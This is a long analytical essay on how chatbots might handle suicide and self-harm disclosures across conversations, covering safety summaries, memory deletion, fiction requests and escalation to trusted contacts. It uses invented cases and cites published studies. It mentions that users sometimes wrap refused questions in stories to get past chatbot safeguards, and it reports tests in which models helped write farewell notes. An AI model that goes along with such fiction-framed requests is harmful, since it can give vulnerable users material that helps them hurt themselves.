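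The confidence interval for the first ratio, 0.80 to 0.83, is also far too narrow for a study with 1,536 suicides. Even with 500 deaths in each group, the interval would be about 0.72 to 0.93. The association may be real, but the study can't show that a visit on day 5 is better than one on day 20.

Selection can also make less contact look protective. In one analysis that van Gelderen and colleagues describe, patients who had less contact with services after discharge were less likely to die by suicide, probably because clinicians had correctly judged that they needed less.

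*Implementation of mental health service recommendations in England and Wales* (While, Bickley and colleagues, 2012) compared suicide rates before and after services adopted nine recommended changes. The rate fell most after services introduced 24-hour crisis teams, from 11.44 to 9.32 suicides per 10,000 patients a year. A written policy of following patients up within seven days of discharge had no clear effect on the overall rate, though suicides within three months of discharge fell from 2.48 to 1.95 per 10,000. In the first week after discharge, the period the policy was about, they fell from 0.36 to 0.31, which could be chance.

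Services that hadn't made a given change saw no significant fall, so a general downward trend probably doesn't explain the results. But many services made several changes within a few years, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

### Does it have to be the same person?

Patients often say they want to keep the same clinician, and it's understandable not to want to explain self-harm to one stranger after another. But there is only thin evidence that this continuity prevents suicide. Engström's team found 17 studies, none randomised, covering about 300,000 people with serious mental illness. They concluded that relational continuity may prevent early deaths, including suicides, but rated the certainty as low.

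Their one study of suicide itself, in 121,933 US veterans, favoured continuity in only one of three analyses. It also measured how regularly patients had appointments, not whether they saw the same person. In another study, of 7,302 patients in five European countries, those who kept the same psychiatrist after leaving hospital were readmitted about as often as those who changed. The Cochrane review *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm in adults* (2016) found only one trial comparing the same therapist with a different one. The trial had 136 participants and was inconclusive about repeat self-harm.

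Research on staff turnover provides indirect evidence. *Mental health service changes, organisational factors, and patient suicide in England* (2016) found that suicide rates tended to be higher in organisations with more turnover among non-medical staff, and that safety improvements were less effective there. Patients losing familiar staff could be the reason, but bad management could also explain both the turnover and the suicide rates.

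For chatbots, this evidence supports making sure that people reach their next appointment more than it supports preserving a bond with one particular model.

### How OpenAI's safety summaries work

ChatGPT's ordinary memory is there to personalise replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate system of safety summaries, announced that May:

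1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about something the user said that bears on suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when it should do this.
2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, but has not said how long.
3. In a later conversation, ChatGPT uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT then interprets the new message in light of the note. It may try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

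Suppose someone says on Monday that they want to die, and on Thursday starts a new conversation with a factual question that would be harmless from almost anyone else. Without the note, ChatGPT would receive only the question.

This is closer to an alert on a medical record than to a therapist's notes. It is meant to make ChatGPT more careful, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it prompts ChatGPT to ask how the person has been since Monday. ChatGPT would have to rely on ordinary memory to recall that Priya has found a walk to the café helps, or that her sister Anjali now knows.

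The time limit also suits a brief crisis better than persistent disclosure. If a note lasted 30 days (an invented figure) and Owen stayed away for six weeks, the system would treat him as a new user when he returned.

### What the results leave out

OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI gives no baseline for either figure. If these are relative increases, a 39% improvement could mean going from 50% safe responses to about 70%, leaving 30 unsafe responses in every 100, or from 70% to 97%, leaving three. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so neither number would be the failure rate in everyday use.

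In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could reflect some serious errors or many minor ones, and the difference matters a lot to the person being summarized. About one in six summaries would be badly wrong if every score were either 5 or 1, while two thirds would contain a minor slip if every imperfect summary scored 4.

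OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about most conversations, but we can learn little from an average over everyday chats about the few people whose summaries are wrong. None of the results show whether users felt understood, told anyone else or harmed themselves less often.

Anthropic and Google added memory features to Claude and Gemini in 2025, along with private modes that keep a conversation out of memory. The memory features are comparable to ChatGPT's ordinary memory, not to its safety summaries. When Google launched temporary chats in August 2025, it said it would keep them for up to 72 hours, whereas OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* allows OpenAI to keep its own for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

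### When a note is wrong

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot how to support her brother, who has just told her he is suicidal, and the chatbot records the suicidal thoughts as hers. A month later she asks a routine question about her own prescription. The chatbot gives a guarded answer and a crisis line number, and she doesn't know why.

Marta could fix an ordinary memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to edit or delete saved memories, and how to see some of the sources behind a personalised reply. It lists no way to view or correct the separate safety context. One argument for this restriction is that someone intent on dying could otherwise delete the one note that would make ChatGPT careful. But it also means Marta can't see the error in hers.

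More specific notes would prevent some of these errors. The label "suicidal" could stay on someone's record for years, while "said on 3 March that her brother had told her he was suicidal" is harder to misread. Before relying on a note, the chatbot can also ask Marta whether it was her brother she had been worried about.

For someone who has agreed to be remembered, a useful record would hold more than warnings. This is an untested proposal for what it might contain, using Priya's conversations:

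| What to carry over | Example | When to check or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| What she disclosed, in her own terms | "3 March: self-harmed last night, didn't want to die" | Keep the date attached, so that it doesn't read as current |
| What is usual for her | Suicidal thoughts after late shifts, no plan | Check after a long gap or a major change |
| Her safety plan | The latest version only | Replace it whenever she changes it |
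| Who knows | Anjali | Ask before relying on it, because relationships change |
| Unfinished business | Doctor's appointment on Thursday | Remove it once she has said how it went |

Priya should be able to read and change all of this. She should also be able to keep it off the screen, since a friend might pick up her phone to choose music.

### When someone wants it forgotten

People have good reasons to want a disclosure erased. They may be ashamed of it, share a computer with a parent, or feel better and not want to be reminded of it. Others may want it erased because they are planning to hurt themselves. A chatbot can't reliably tell these reasons apart, but it can kindly ask once whether anything has changed.

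Making a chatbot forget something takes more steps than users might expect. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the subject less likely to come up but leaves the original chat in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove something fully, the user has to delete both the chat and the saved memory. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. OpenAI also says it schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep them.

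Turning off memory or using a temporary chat doesn't disable what OpenAI calls "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether deleting a conversation also deletes a safety summary based on it.

A chatbot should never say "I've forgotten that" unless it is true. It could say that it won't bring the subject up again, explain how to delete the conversation, and add that the company may keep a limited safety record for a while. Some people will dislike that answer. But if they are told a disclosure has been forgotten and later discover that it still affects replies, they have good reason not to make another one.

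The case for keeping a short safety record against someone's wishes is strongest in the days after they describe a plan to end their life. It is much weaker for non-suicidal self-injury from a year ago. A fixed, published expiry date would let people know when the record will be deleted and limit the damage if it is wrong.

### When the model or the app disappears

Notes can carry over to a new model, but the style of the replies may change. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

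An update can change more than a chatbot's tone. In Nepal's tests, newer versions of the same chatbot stopped suggesting outside help sooner than older versions did. If an update arrived between Owen's tenth and eleventh disclosures, the chatbot might drop the question of telling Beth without either of them having decided to. With users' permission, developers could test for this by giving the old and new models the same long histories and comparing their next replies.

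An app's closure is more abrupt. Woebot Health closed its therapy app on June 30, 2025. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some were indifferent, others compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. The survey didn't measure self-harm, and people who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer.

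Therapists prepare patients for the end of treatment, and a company can do much of the same cheaply. It can give several weeks' notice, tell people who to contact instead, and let them download their history and safety plan in a form they can read without the app. It should avoid switching models during a conversation about self-harm.

### Coming back after a silence

Suppose Owen writes again after ten weeks of silence. He may have got better, tried a different chatbot or had a terrible time. He may also have been in hospital, in which case he may now be in his most dangerous weeks.

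What the chatbot knows about Owen's usual state is now out of date, so it should ask the fuller safety questions again if he mentions suicidal thoughts. Otherwise it can ask an open question, such as "It's been a while. How have things been?", which leaves him free to raise the subject himself. Opening with his suicidal thoughts when he has come to ask about a spreadsheet would be intrusive, and asking after Beth could hurt if she has left. If he has just come out of hospital, the most useful question may be whether he has a follow-up appointment and how he will get there.

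Should the chatbot have written to him during those ten weeks? Some products do contact users first. Woebot sent daily check-in prompts. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training customisable chatbots to follow up with users unprompted, within 14 days and only if the user had sent at least five messages. The chatbot would stop if the user ignored the first follow-up. These messages were meant to keep people using the product, not to check on someone who self-harms and has gone quiet.

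Trials of letters and texts give some support for scheduled messages, though most of the messages came from services that already knew the patient. Van Gelderen's team describe a trial with adolescents leaving hospital in which adding supportive texts to a safety plan reduced the intensity of suicidal urges, but follow-up phone calls had no effect on attempts. These findings do not show that a message from a chatbot company would help.

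The company could reasonably test check-ins that the person has asked for. At a calm moment, the chatbot could ask Owen whether he would like a message if he hasn't written for three weeks, and what it should say. The notification should reveal nothing on a locked screen. The message should need no reply, make clear that no human is reading, and be easy to stop. The company should leave these messages out of its engagement targets, because it is a good result when a person no longer needs the chatbot.

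### Handing over to a clinician

Many people who confide in a chatbot already have a therapist or doctor who could act on what they say but doesn't know about it. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist, for example, did not know what she had told a chatbot. In such cases, a warm handoff means helping the person tell their clinician, which is often easier than finding a new one.

The nearest evidence is *Association between continuity of care and attendance of post-discharge follow-up* (Wong, Chu and colleagues, 2024), a study of under-18s who came to emergency departments in and around East London in a mental health crisis. The odds of attending the follow-up appointment were 3.66 times as high (1.65 to 8.13) when the clinician who offered it had already seen the young person in hospital. Having the same team but not the same clinician made no clear difference (1.26, 0.81 to 1.95).

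About 93% of the young people attended, leaving out cancellations, so an odds ratio of 3.66 corresponds to a rise from about 92% to 98%, or from eight missed appointments in 100 to two. The paper describes this as more than tripling attendance, which is impossible when most attended anyway. The improvement would still be worthwhile, but the familiar clinician may not be the cause. Clinicians may have kept the patients who most needed them, and weekend discharges could have led to both a new clinician and a longer wait.

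Passing on information without a meeting is less dependable. *Primary care contact, clinical management, and suicide risk following discharge* examined English patients who died by suicide after leaving psychiatric hospitals. More than 40% of those who died within two weeks of discharge had consulted a GP in that time, but the researchers seldom found evidence that the hospital had written to the GP about it. If hospitals can't reliably get a letter to a doctor, a chatbot company shouldn't assume that a clinician will read an automated message.

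The person can carry the information instead. With Priya's permission, the chatbot could draft half a page for her doctor, covering what she has been doing, how often, what has changed lately and what has helped. She would check it, take out anything she wanted to keep private, and bring it on her phone or on paper. If she couldn't face starting the conversation, she could hand it to the doctor to read. For someone who finds phoning the surgery hardest, the chatbot could help them make the call during the chat and stay with them until the appointment is booked.

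None of this is fast enough for someone in immediate danger. For everyone else, the handoff continues after the note is written, because so many people miss the appointment. Priya's appointment is on Thursday, so the chatbot can ask on Friday whether she went.

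## What should a chatbot do when the subject is raised as fiction?

Owen might ask the chatbot to help with a short story about a man who lies awake hoping not to wake up, and say nothing about himself. He may just be writing a story. Suicide is an old subject in literature, and some people who write about it have personal experience of it. He may also be telling the chatbot how he feels in a form he can take back if it responds badly. Other people use a story to get information the chatbot would otherwise refuse to give, and this has sometimes worked.

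A request can serve more than one of these purposes. Owen could be writing a good story that is also about himself, and a story he began for fun in May could mean something different to him by July.

### What one message can't show

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a story about a suicidal character, and 50 of them are really writing about themselves. (These numbers are all invented.) The character's life resembles the writer's in 40 of those 50 cases, but also in 190 of the other 950, because writers borrow from their own lives. A resemblance therefore raises the chance that the story is about the writer from 5% to only about 17%. Suppose also that 20 of the 50 had told the chatbot within the past month that they were having suicidal thoughts, compared with 10 of the 950. If the chatbot has a record of such a disclosure, the chance is about 67%.

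The chatbot needs some history to notice the resemblance, since it can't tell that a character has Owen's job unless it knows what Owen does. But a third of the people with a recent disclosure in this example are just writing a story, so the history is a reason to ask whether the story is about them, not to assume it is. A lack of history isn't very reassuring either, because 30 of the 50 had told the chatbot nothing.

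A long history can also show how a project has changed. Subplots, an editor and six months of drafts suggest that the person really is writing a novel. But if the requests shift from what the character feels to practical facts that no reader would need, the person may want the facts more than the story. Someone might also ask a question directly, get a refusal, and return the next day with the same question inside a story. A chatbot that could see only the second conversation could not recognise the repeat.

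Chatbots are generally worse at noticing distress when users express it indirectly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, including one that used 300 role-played conversations about suicide designed by 50 clinicians. The models handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. They did less well in a separate test on eating disorders, where some users presented their symptoms as dieting, discipline or fitness. Neither test was about fiction, but fiction can disguise distress in much the same way.

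### What Transluce found

Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies how AI systems behave, published a much larger test on August 31, 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 model variants from eight developers. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

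The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models had. But they were still willing to help with creative writing when the details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models aren't good at detecting this and go on helping with the task. Many replies urged the user to seek support and then supplied what the user had asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply harmful material without any supportive words, but including a hotline number doesn't make it safe to write a farewell note.

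Transluce's summary reports that models were generally willing to write fiction, but helped with preparing for death, such as by writing farewell notes to loved ones, in a few remaining instances. Axios groups farewell notes with creative writing as things most models were too willing to help with. The distinction matters because a farewell note to a real person has an obvious use, whereas a story about suicide may be harmless or even helpful.

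Transluce calls the creative writing a "gray area". Half of its 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. The fiction results therefore show what models will write, but not how many people such writing would hurt. Transluce also designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, so the results don't show how often models respond this way in everyday use.

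The conversations averaged about 20 messages, so, like the other simulations, they can't show what happens when someone discloses self-harm and starts a story three months later.

Transluce also compared models in the companies' apps with the same models accessed directly. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This makes it less likely that an app's extra layers would have improved the weaker models' results in the tests by Nepal, Peart and their colleagues, though those tests measured different things.

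### What the developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) barred models from giving detailed, actionable steps for anything that could harm people, whatever the context. It allowed them to translate, summarise or correct text the user supplied, even text they wouldn't have written themselves, provided they added no dangerous detail and filled no gaps. Applied to fiction, this would let a model fix the grammar in a bleak chapter but not make a vague description of self-harm more accurate.

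The Spec also has a rule on self-harm itself. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI let models discuss suicide thoughtfully in a fictional setting if the user had expressed no suicidal inclination of their own. That condition is fairly easy to apply within one conversation but much harder to apply to Owen, who expressed such an inclination last Sunday and has now opened a new chat to work on a story.

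OpenAI replaced the Spec on October 29, 2026, with a version built around five values, including harm minimization and care (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what the person intends (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). This supports reading Owen's story in light of what he has said before. But Owen's story is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in practice to the old one and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for such cases.

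For users under 18, OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with self-harm, suicide and graphic content, and with romantic role-play.

Anthropic's published protocol for self-harm relies partly on a banner that links to crisis services. Automated detection triggers the banner for Claude users who seem to be expressing suicidal thoughts or are working with fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. It appears outside Claude's reply, so it doesn't interrupt the story and a writer can ignore it. However, the novelist and the person in crisis see the same banner, and someone who has been writing for months will probably have stopped noticing it.

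*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, counts refusing to engage with fiction among the failures of an overcautious model. In tests that Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused about 3 in 4,000 harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, and responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly dangerous ones. Anthropic classed fiction as ambiguous, along with research questions and indirect expressions of distress, and published no separate score for ambiguous requests.

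### Does writing or reading about it help?

The psychologist James Pennebaker developed the best-known form of expressive writing, in which people write about an upsetting experience for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four days. Joanne Frattaroli (2006) pooled 146 randomised studies of expressive writing and found a real but very small average benefit (a correlation of 0.075). Jill Hooley and colleagues (2018) tested it with 144 people who self-injured, comparing it with ordinary journaling and with writing about their own good qualities. Self-injury fell in all three groups, and expressive writing had no clear advantage.

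These results are a reason not to discourage someone from writing about pain, but they don't show that writing treats self-harm. The participants wrote in their own words about their own lives. If Owen gives the chatbot two lines and it returns 900 polished words, he hasn't done the kind of writing the researchers tested. He might get more from a chatbot that asks what the man in the story sees when he looks at the clock and lets Owen write the answer.

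Researchers have more evidence on the effects of reading and watching. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2010) studied 497 Austrian newspaper reports and found that suicide rates tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide without acting on it. They named this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of suicide. Repeated coverage of the same suicide was associated with higher rates. The researchers couldn't show that the articles caused either change, since newspapers don't choose their stories at random.

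In 2022, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled randomised trials of stories about hope and recovery. Among people who were already vulnerable, the stories reduced suicidal ideation slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The stories had no clear effect on people's willingness to seek help.

The evidence of harm is strongest for news about real people. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of reporting on celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the reports. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. This is a good reason to leave the method out of fiction as well as news, although the evidence comes from news.

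Results for fiction are more disputed. In the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* (2017), a teenager kills herself and leaves tapes for the people she blames, so her death achieves something she wanted. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues found that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were about 29% higher than expected in the month after its release. Daniel Romer reanalysed the data and argued that the series had no clear effect, partly because the rise had begun a month earlier.

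In a laboratory experiment, Benedikt Till and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 95 adults to watch different films. Participants who already had more suicidal thoughts than others became somewhat more suicidal if their film ended in the main character's suicide, but not if the main character came through a crisis. The study was small and measured only short-term changes.

No one appears to have tested the effects of stories written by a chatbot. They could be stronger than the effects of films, because the chatbot fits each story to the life of one reader, who may be the person most at risk. A chatbot writing with Owen should therefore be wary of an ending in which the man's death brings him peace and solves everyone's problems, though not every story needs a happy ending.

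### A rule for the reply

One workable rule is for the chatbot to keep helping with the story, leave out operational detail however the person frames the request, and ask how the writer is doing when earlier conversations give it a reason to. Operational detail means anything that would help someone carry out self-harm or hide it. Because the chatbot always leaves this out, it doesn't need to guess why the person is asking. A scene can still be truthful about what the character feels, who finds out and how the family grieves.

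The chatbot should step out of the story and ask in its own voice whether the user is also writing about himself. To Owen it might write: "I'm happy to keep going with this. His Sundays sound like yours, though. Is some of this about you tonight?" If he says yes, the chatbot asks its usual safety questions. If he says no, it accepts his answer and returns to the story.

The following five invented cases illustrate the rule. Ruth, a novelist, has been working on a book with a chatbot since spring.

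| Request | What the chatbot knows | Reply | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants to write the chapter in which her main character dies | Months of drafts and no disclosure | Helps with the chapter, without operational detail | Ruth may be writing about herself and never have said so |
| Owen wants a story about a man who dreads Sundays | Many disclosures, most of them on Sundays | Helps, and asks whether some of it is about him | He may find the question intrusive, or say no when the answer is yes |
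| A stranger wants a poem about suicide | Nothing | Writes it with care, and mentions support briefly | The poem may be a first disclosure |
| Ruth asks for practical details to make the scene accurate | The same drafts | Declines the details and suggests what the scene could show instead | She gets a less technical scene than she wanted |
| Owen wants the man in the story to write a last letter to Beth | Beth is his girlfriend | Doesn't write it, and asks directly whether he is thinking of ending his life | He may have borrowed her name without thinking |

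The last case is the easiest to get wrong, because the request still looks like part of the story. Real names are a strong warning sign. Schwettmann told Axios that a friend had written fiction about suicide with Claude, and that Claude had predicted in it how Schwettmann would react. Nothing in that account suggests that the friend was in danger, but once a story includes the reactions of real friends, the chatbot should ask about the person writing it. Owen may in fact have something to say to Beth, and the chatbot can offer to help him write a letter about how bad Sundays have become, which he could give her this week.

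The rule works least well when the chatbot has no history with the user, which is always the case in a temporary chat or when memory is turned off. The chatbot then has only the text to go on, so it should ask whenever the text gives it a reason to, for example if the speaker of the poem plans to die by suicide tonight.

Role-play needs a stricter rule than fiction like Ruth's novel. When one of Ruth's characters tells another to give up, she reads the line as its author, but a companion character who says it is speaking directly to the user. A chatbot shouldn't encourage the user to die, even in character, and if the user seems to be in danger, it should drop the character and speak plainly.

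Changing course can be difficult after a long session, because the chatbot's own earlier messages make it more likely to continue in the same direction. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has tested whether a new model can recover when it takes over older models' conversations, some of which had gone badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Newer models can therefore change course, but Anthropic did not report how well they do so when the earlier messages are a story.

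### The cost of each mistake

In the invented group of 1,000, a chatbot that asked only the people with a recent disclosure would reach 20 of the 50 who were writing about themselves and bother 10 ordinary writers. If it asked whenever the character resembled the writer, it would reach 40 and bother 190. If it refused every request, it would turn away 950 ordinary writers, and the other 50 would lose what may be the only way they have found to raise the subject. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds to answer, so a chatbot can ask on fairly weak evidence, but it should need much stronger evidence before it stops helping with a story.

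Even a brief question becomes insulting if the chatbot asks it with every chapter. Suppose Ruth had told the chatbot in January that she self-harmed in her twenties, and that the novel draws on those years. She has knowledge that most writers on the subject lack, and a chatbot that keeps checking on her treats that knowledge as a symptom. If she feels treated like a patient, she may take the manuscript elsewhere. One question near the start of the project is reasonable. After that, a dated note that she is well and writing from experience should be enough until something changes.

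The opposite mistake is harder to notice because every session can look productive. Over six weeks, the chatbot might help Owen sharpen the man's reasons for dying, cut the scene where his brother calls and make the ending more peaceful, adding a kind sentence about support each time. Owen would have a better story but also a more persuasive case for ending his own life, and Beth would still know nothing about his Sundays. The chatbot could have asked him in the first week whether the man was partly him without spoiling the story.

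## When should a human be brought in, and who?

Suppose the chatbot asks Owen whether the man in his story is partly him, and Owen says yes and that he has chosen a date. The chatbot can ask more questions and urge him to call someone, but it can't sit with him or take him to hospital, so the most important thing now is for another person to find out in time.

### The people who could help

Escalation means involving a human rather than relying on the chatbot's reply alone. The options differ in who finds out and what that person can do.

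| Step | Who acts | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | The chatbot | Ask about danger, suggest people to contact | No human knows |
| Company reviewer | Trained staff | Check the software's judgement, decide whether to alert someone | May never speak to the person |
| Chosen contact | A friend, relative or caregiver | Check in, visit, stay overnight | May be asleep or out of reach |
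| Parent, for a minor | A parent or guardian | Stay close, arrange care, make the home safer | Home may be part of the problem |
| Crisis service | A trained counsellor | Talk immediately and help make a plan | The person usually has to make contact |
| Emergency services | Ambulance crew or police | Reach someone whose life is in danger | They need a location, and their arrival can be frightening |

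Nobody has to go through these steps in order. Someone who has seriously hurt themselves needs an ambulance, even if the chatbot hasn't tried anything else. When there is more time, it is usually best if the person brings someone in themselves. If Owen texts his brother with the chatbot's help, his brother learns more than an automated notice would tell him, and Owen decides what to share.

Of these people, the company reviewer has the role that is easiest to misunderstand. When a conversation worried Therabot's staff, they contacted the participant, but OpenAI says only that its reviewers read a conversation and decide whether to alert someone else. A user told that "a human will review this" could reasonably expect to hear from that person.

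### Why prediction is a poor basis for deciding

Software probably can't pick out the people who are going to attempt suicide and alert someone only about them. Mental health services have tried to do this for decades with questionnaires and checklists. NCISH's *The assessment of clinical risk in mental health services* (2018) cites a review in which only 5 of every 100 people rated at high risk died by suicide. Some people in the much larger group rated at low risk also died by suicide.

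Machine learning models still don't reliably predict suicide or self-harm. Matthew Spittal and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies of these models. The models put more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed treatment for self-harm in the low-risk group. About 6% of the people they rated at high risk died by suicide.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, therefore advises against using risk scales to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. Its current self-harm guideline, from 2022, also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for either purpose. Services have been slow to follow such advice. NCISH collected the main risk tool from each of the UK's 85 mental health organisations and found that in 80 of them, the tool's result determined what staff did next. In 2024, HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, was still urging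 organisations in its *Interim report* to stop asking for such ratings.

The best-known evidence against these ratings is the finding that staff had judged 88% of 1,538 people who died by suicide to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. The judgements may still have been informative, but even an informative rating can be a bad way to decide who gets help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff see 100,000 patients and rate 3,000 of them at higher risk. If 500 patients die by suicide and 12% of them were in the higher-risk group, that is 60 deaths among 3,000 patients, or 2%. The other 440 deaths are among 97,000 patients, or about 0.45%. The higher-risk patients were more than four times as likely to die, but most deaths were in the low-risk group because it was so much larger.

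A chatbot's task is easier in one respect, because it can recognise that Owen has just said he intends to act tonight without predicting what he will do. It can respond to what he has said and what he needs, and it should also offer help to people who would never have attempted suicide.

### A detector and a million users

Even recognising present danger is difficult at the scale of a popular chatbot. The invented detector described earlier catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The calculation is again illustrative, and it treats OpenAI's 0.15% estimate as the share of users who are at risk, which isn't quite what OpenAI measured.

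Among a million users, the detector would correctly flag 1,350 of the 1,500 at risk and wrongly flag 9,985 others, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

Suppose a human reads every flagged conversation and keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 1,215 correct flags and about 499 wrong ones, so about 71% of the remaining flags are correct.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Share of flags that are correct |
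|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Kept by the reviewer | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |
| At risk but missed by the end | 285 | – | – |

The reviewer made the alerts far more accurate but wrongly dismissed 135 of the 1,500 people, in addition to the 150 the detector had missed.

Review on this scale would also take a very large staff. At the same rates, OpenAI's 900 million users would produce about 10 million flags a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 40,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so it must be sending only a small fraction of such conversations to a human.

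A stricter detector would reduce the workload. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people not at risk, it would produce about 1,000 false flags, and 57% of all its flags would be correct before anyone reviewed them. But a stricter threshold usually misses more people in danger, especially those who hint at it. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal ideation but only 51.9% of implicit ones. If a detector had the same difficulty and everyone at risk spoke indirectly, it would find about 780 of the 1,500.

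The calculation also treats every user as a separate case, but someone like Owen could set off the detector week after week. If one in five of his ordinary Sundays led to a notice, his contact would get about ten false alarms a year and might stop opening them.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that launched in May 2026. The process has five steps:

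1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. Each personal account can have only one contact.
2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
3. If automated monitoring suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
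4. Specially trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice by email, text or app. The notice gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no details or transcripts from the chat.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

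The strongest part of this design is the user's advance consent. Owen could decide while he is calm whom he would want to know if he later had a terrible day. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review under this feature only after ChatGPT has warned the user. The warning could lead someone to stop talking or remove the contact, but secret monitoring would give people a much stronger reason to hide what they feel.

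The hour's wait makes the feature unsuitable for emergencies because people can go from a first thought of suicide to an attempt within minutes, as Deisenhammer's interviews showed. The contact may also take hours to notice the message. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service and tells users not to rely on it alone.

The feature may also do little for people who injure themselves without wanting to die. In May, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm that indicated a serious safety concern, but the current help page mentions only suicide.

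Because the notice gives so little detail, the contact has to find out how serious things are. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask directly about suicide, listen without rushing to solve the problem, and agree on a time to talk again. If they can't reach the user, they can try someone else who might be able to check. They should call emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for a friend who isn't expecting the message. A contact who has already talked with the user about what would help is much better prepared.

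### Do people use it, and does it help?

OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter, her editor and several other users said ChatGPT had never told them about it. A colleague who opened a new account in September received no prompt to set it up. When she asked the voice version about it, it first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing about suicidal thoughts.

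An emergency is a poor time to introduce a feature for naming a trusted contact, because the user has to find a setting, choose someone and wait for them to accept, perhaps in the middle of the night. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

People who have been suicidal seem to want to choose in advance whom to bring in. Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups, and they liked the idea of making that choice while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset.

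People in these groups already talk to others about suicide. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone may be more reluctant to sign up. Many suicidal people believe they are a burden, and she doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome that. For Owen, inviting a contact would mean telling someone for the first time.

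Lockman also pointed out that clinicians are trained to help people choose a contact. Owen would probably think of Beth first, but he has said that her leaving is the thing most likely to put him in danger. If she left, the notice would go to her just after she had moved out. His brother would be a better choice, and having a second contact would be better still.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many notices it has sent, how often reviewers were right, or what happened afterwards. Counting notices wouldn't show whether they helped, because if a contact calls and nothing bad happens, the call may have prevented an attempt or there may have been no danger. OpenAI could learn more by randomly choosing which users ChatGPT invites, on an ordinary day, to set up a contact. With users' consent, it could compare how many of those invited and not invited later told someone, reached care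 or harmed themselves.

### When the user is under 18

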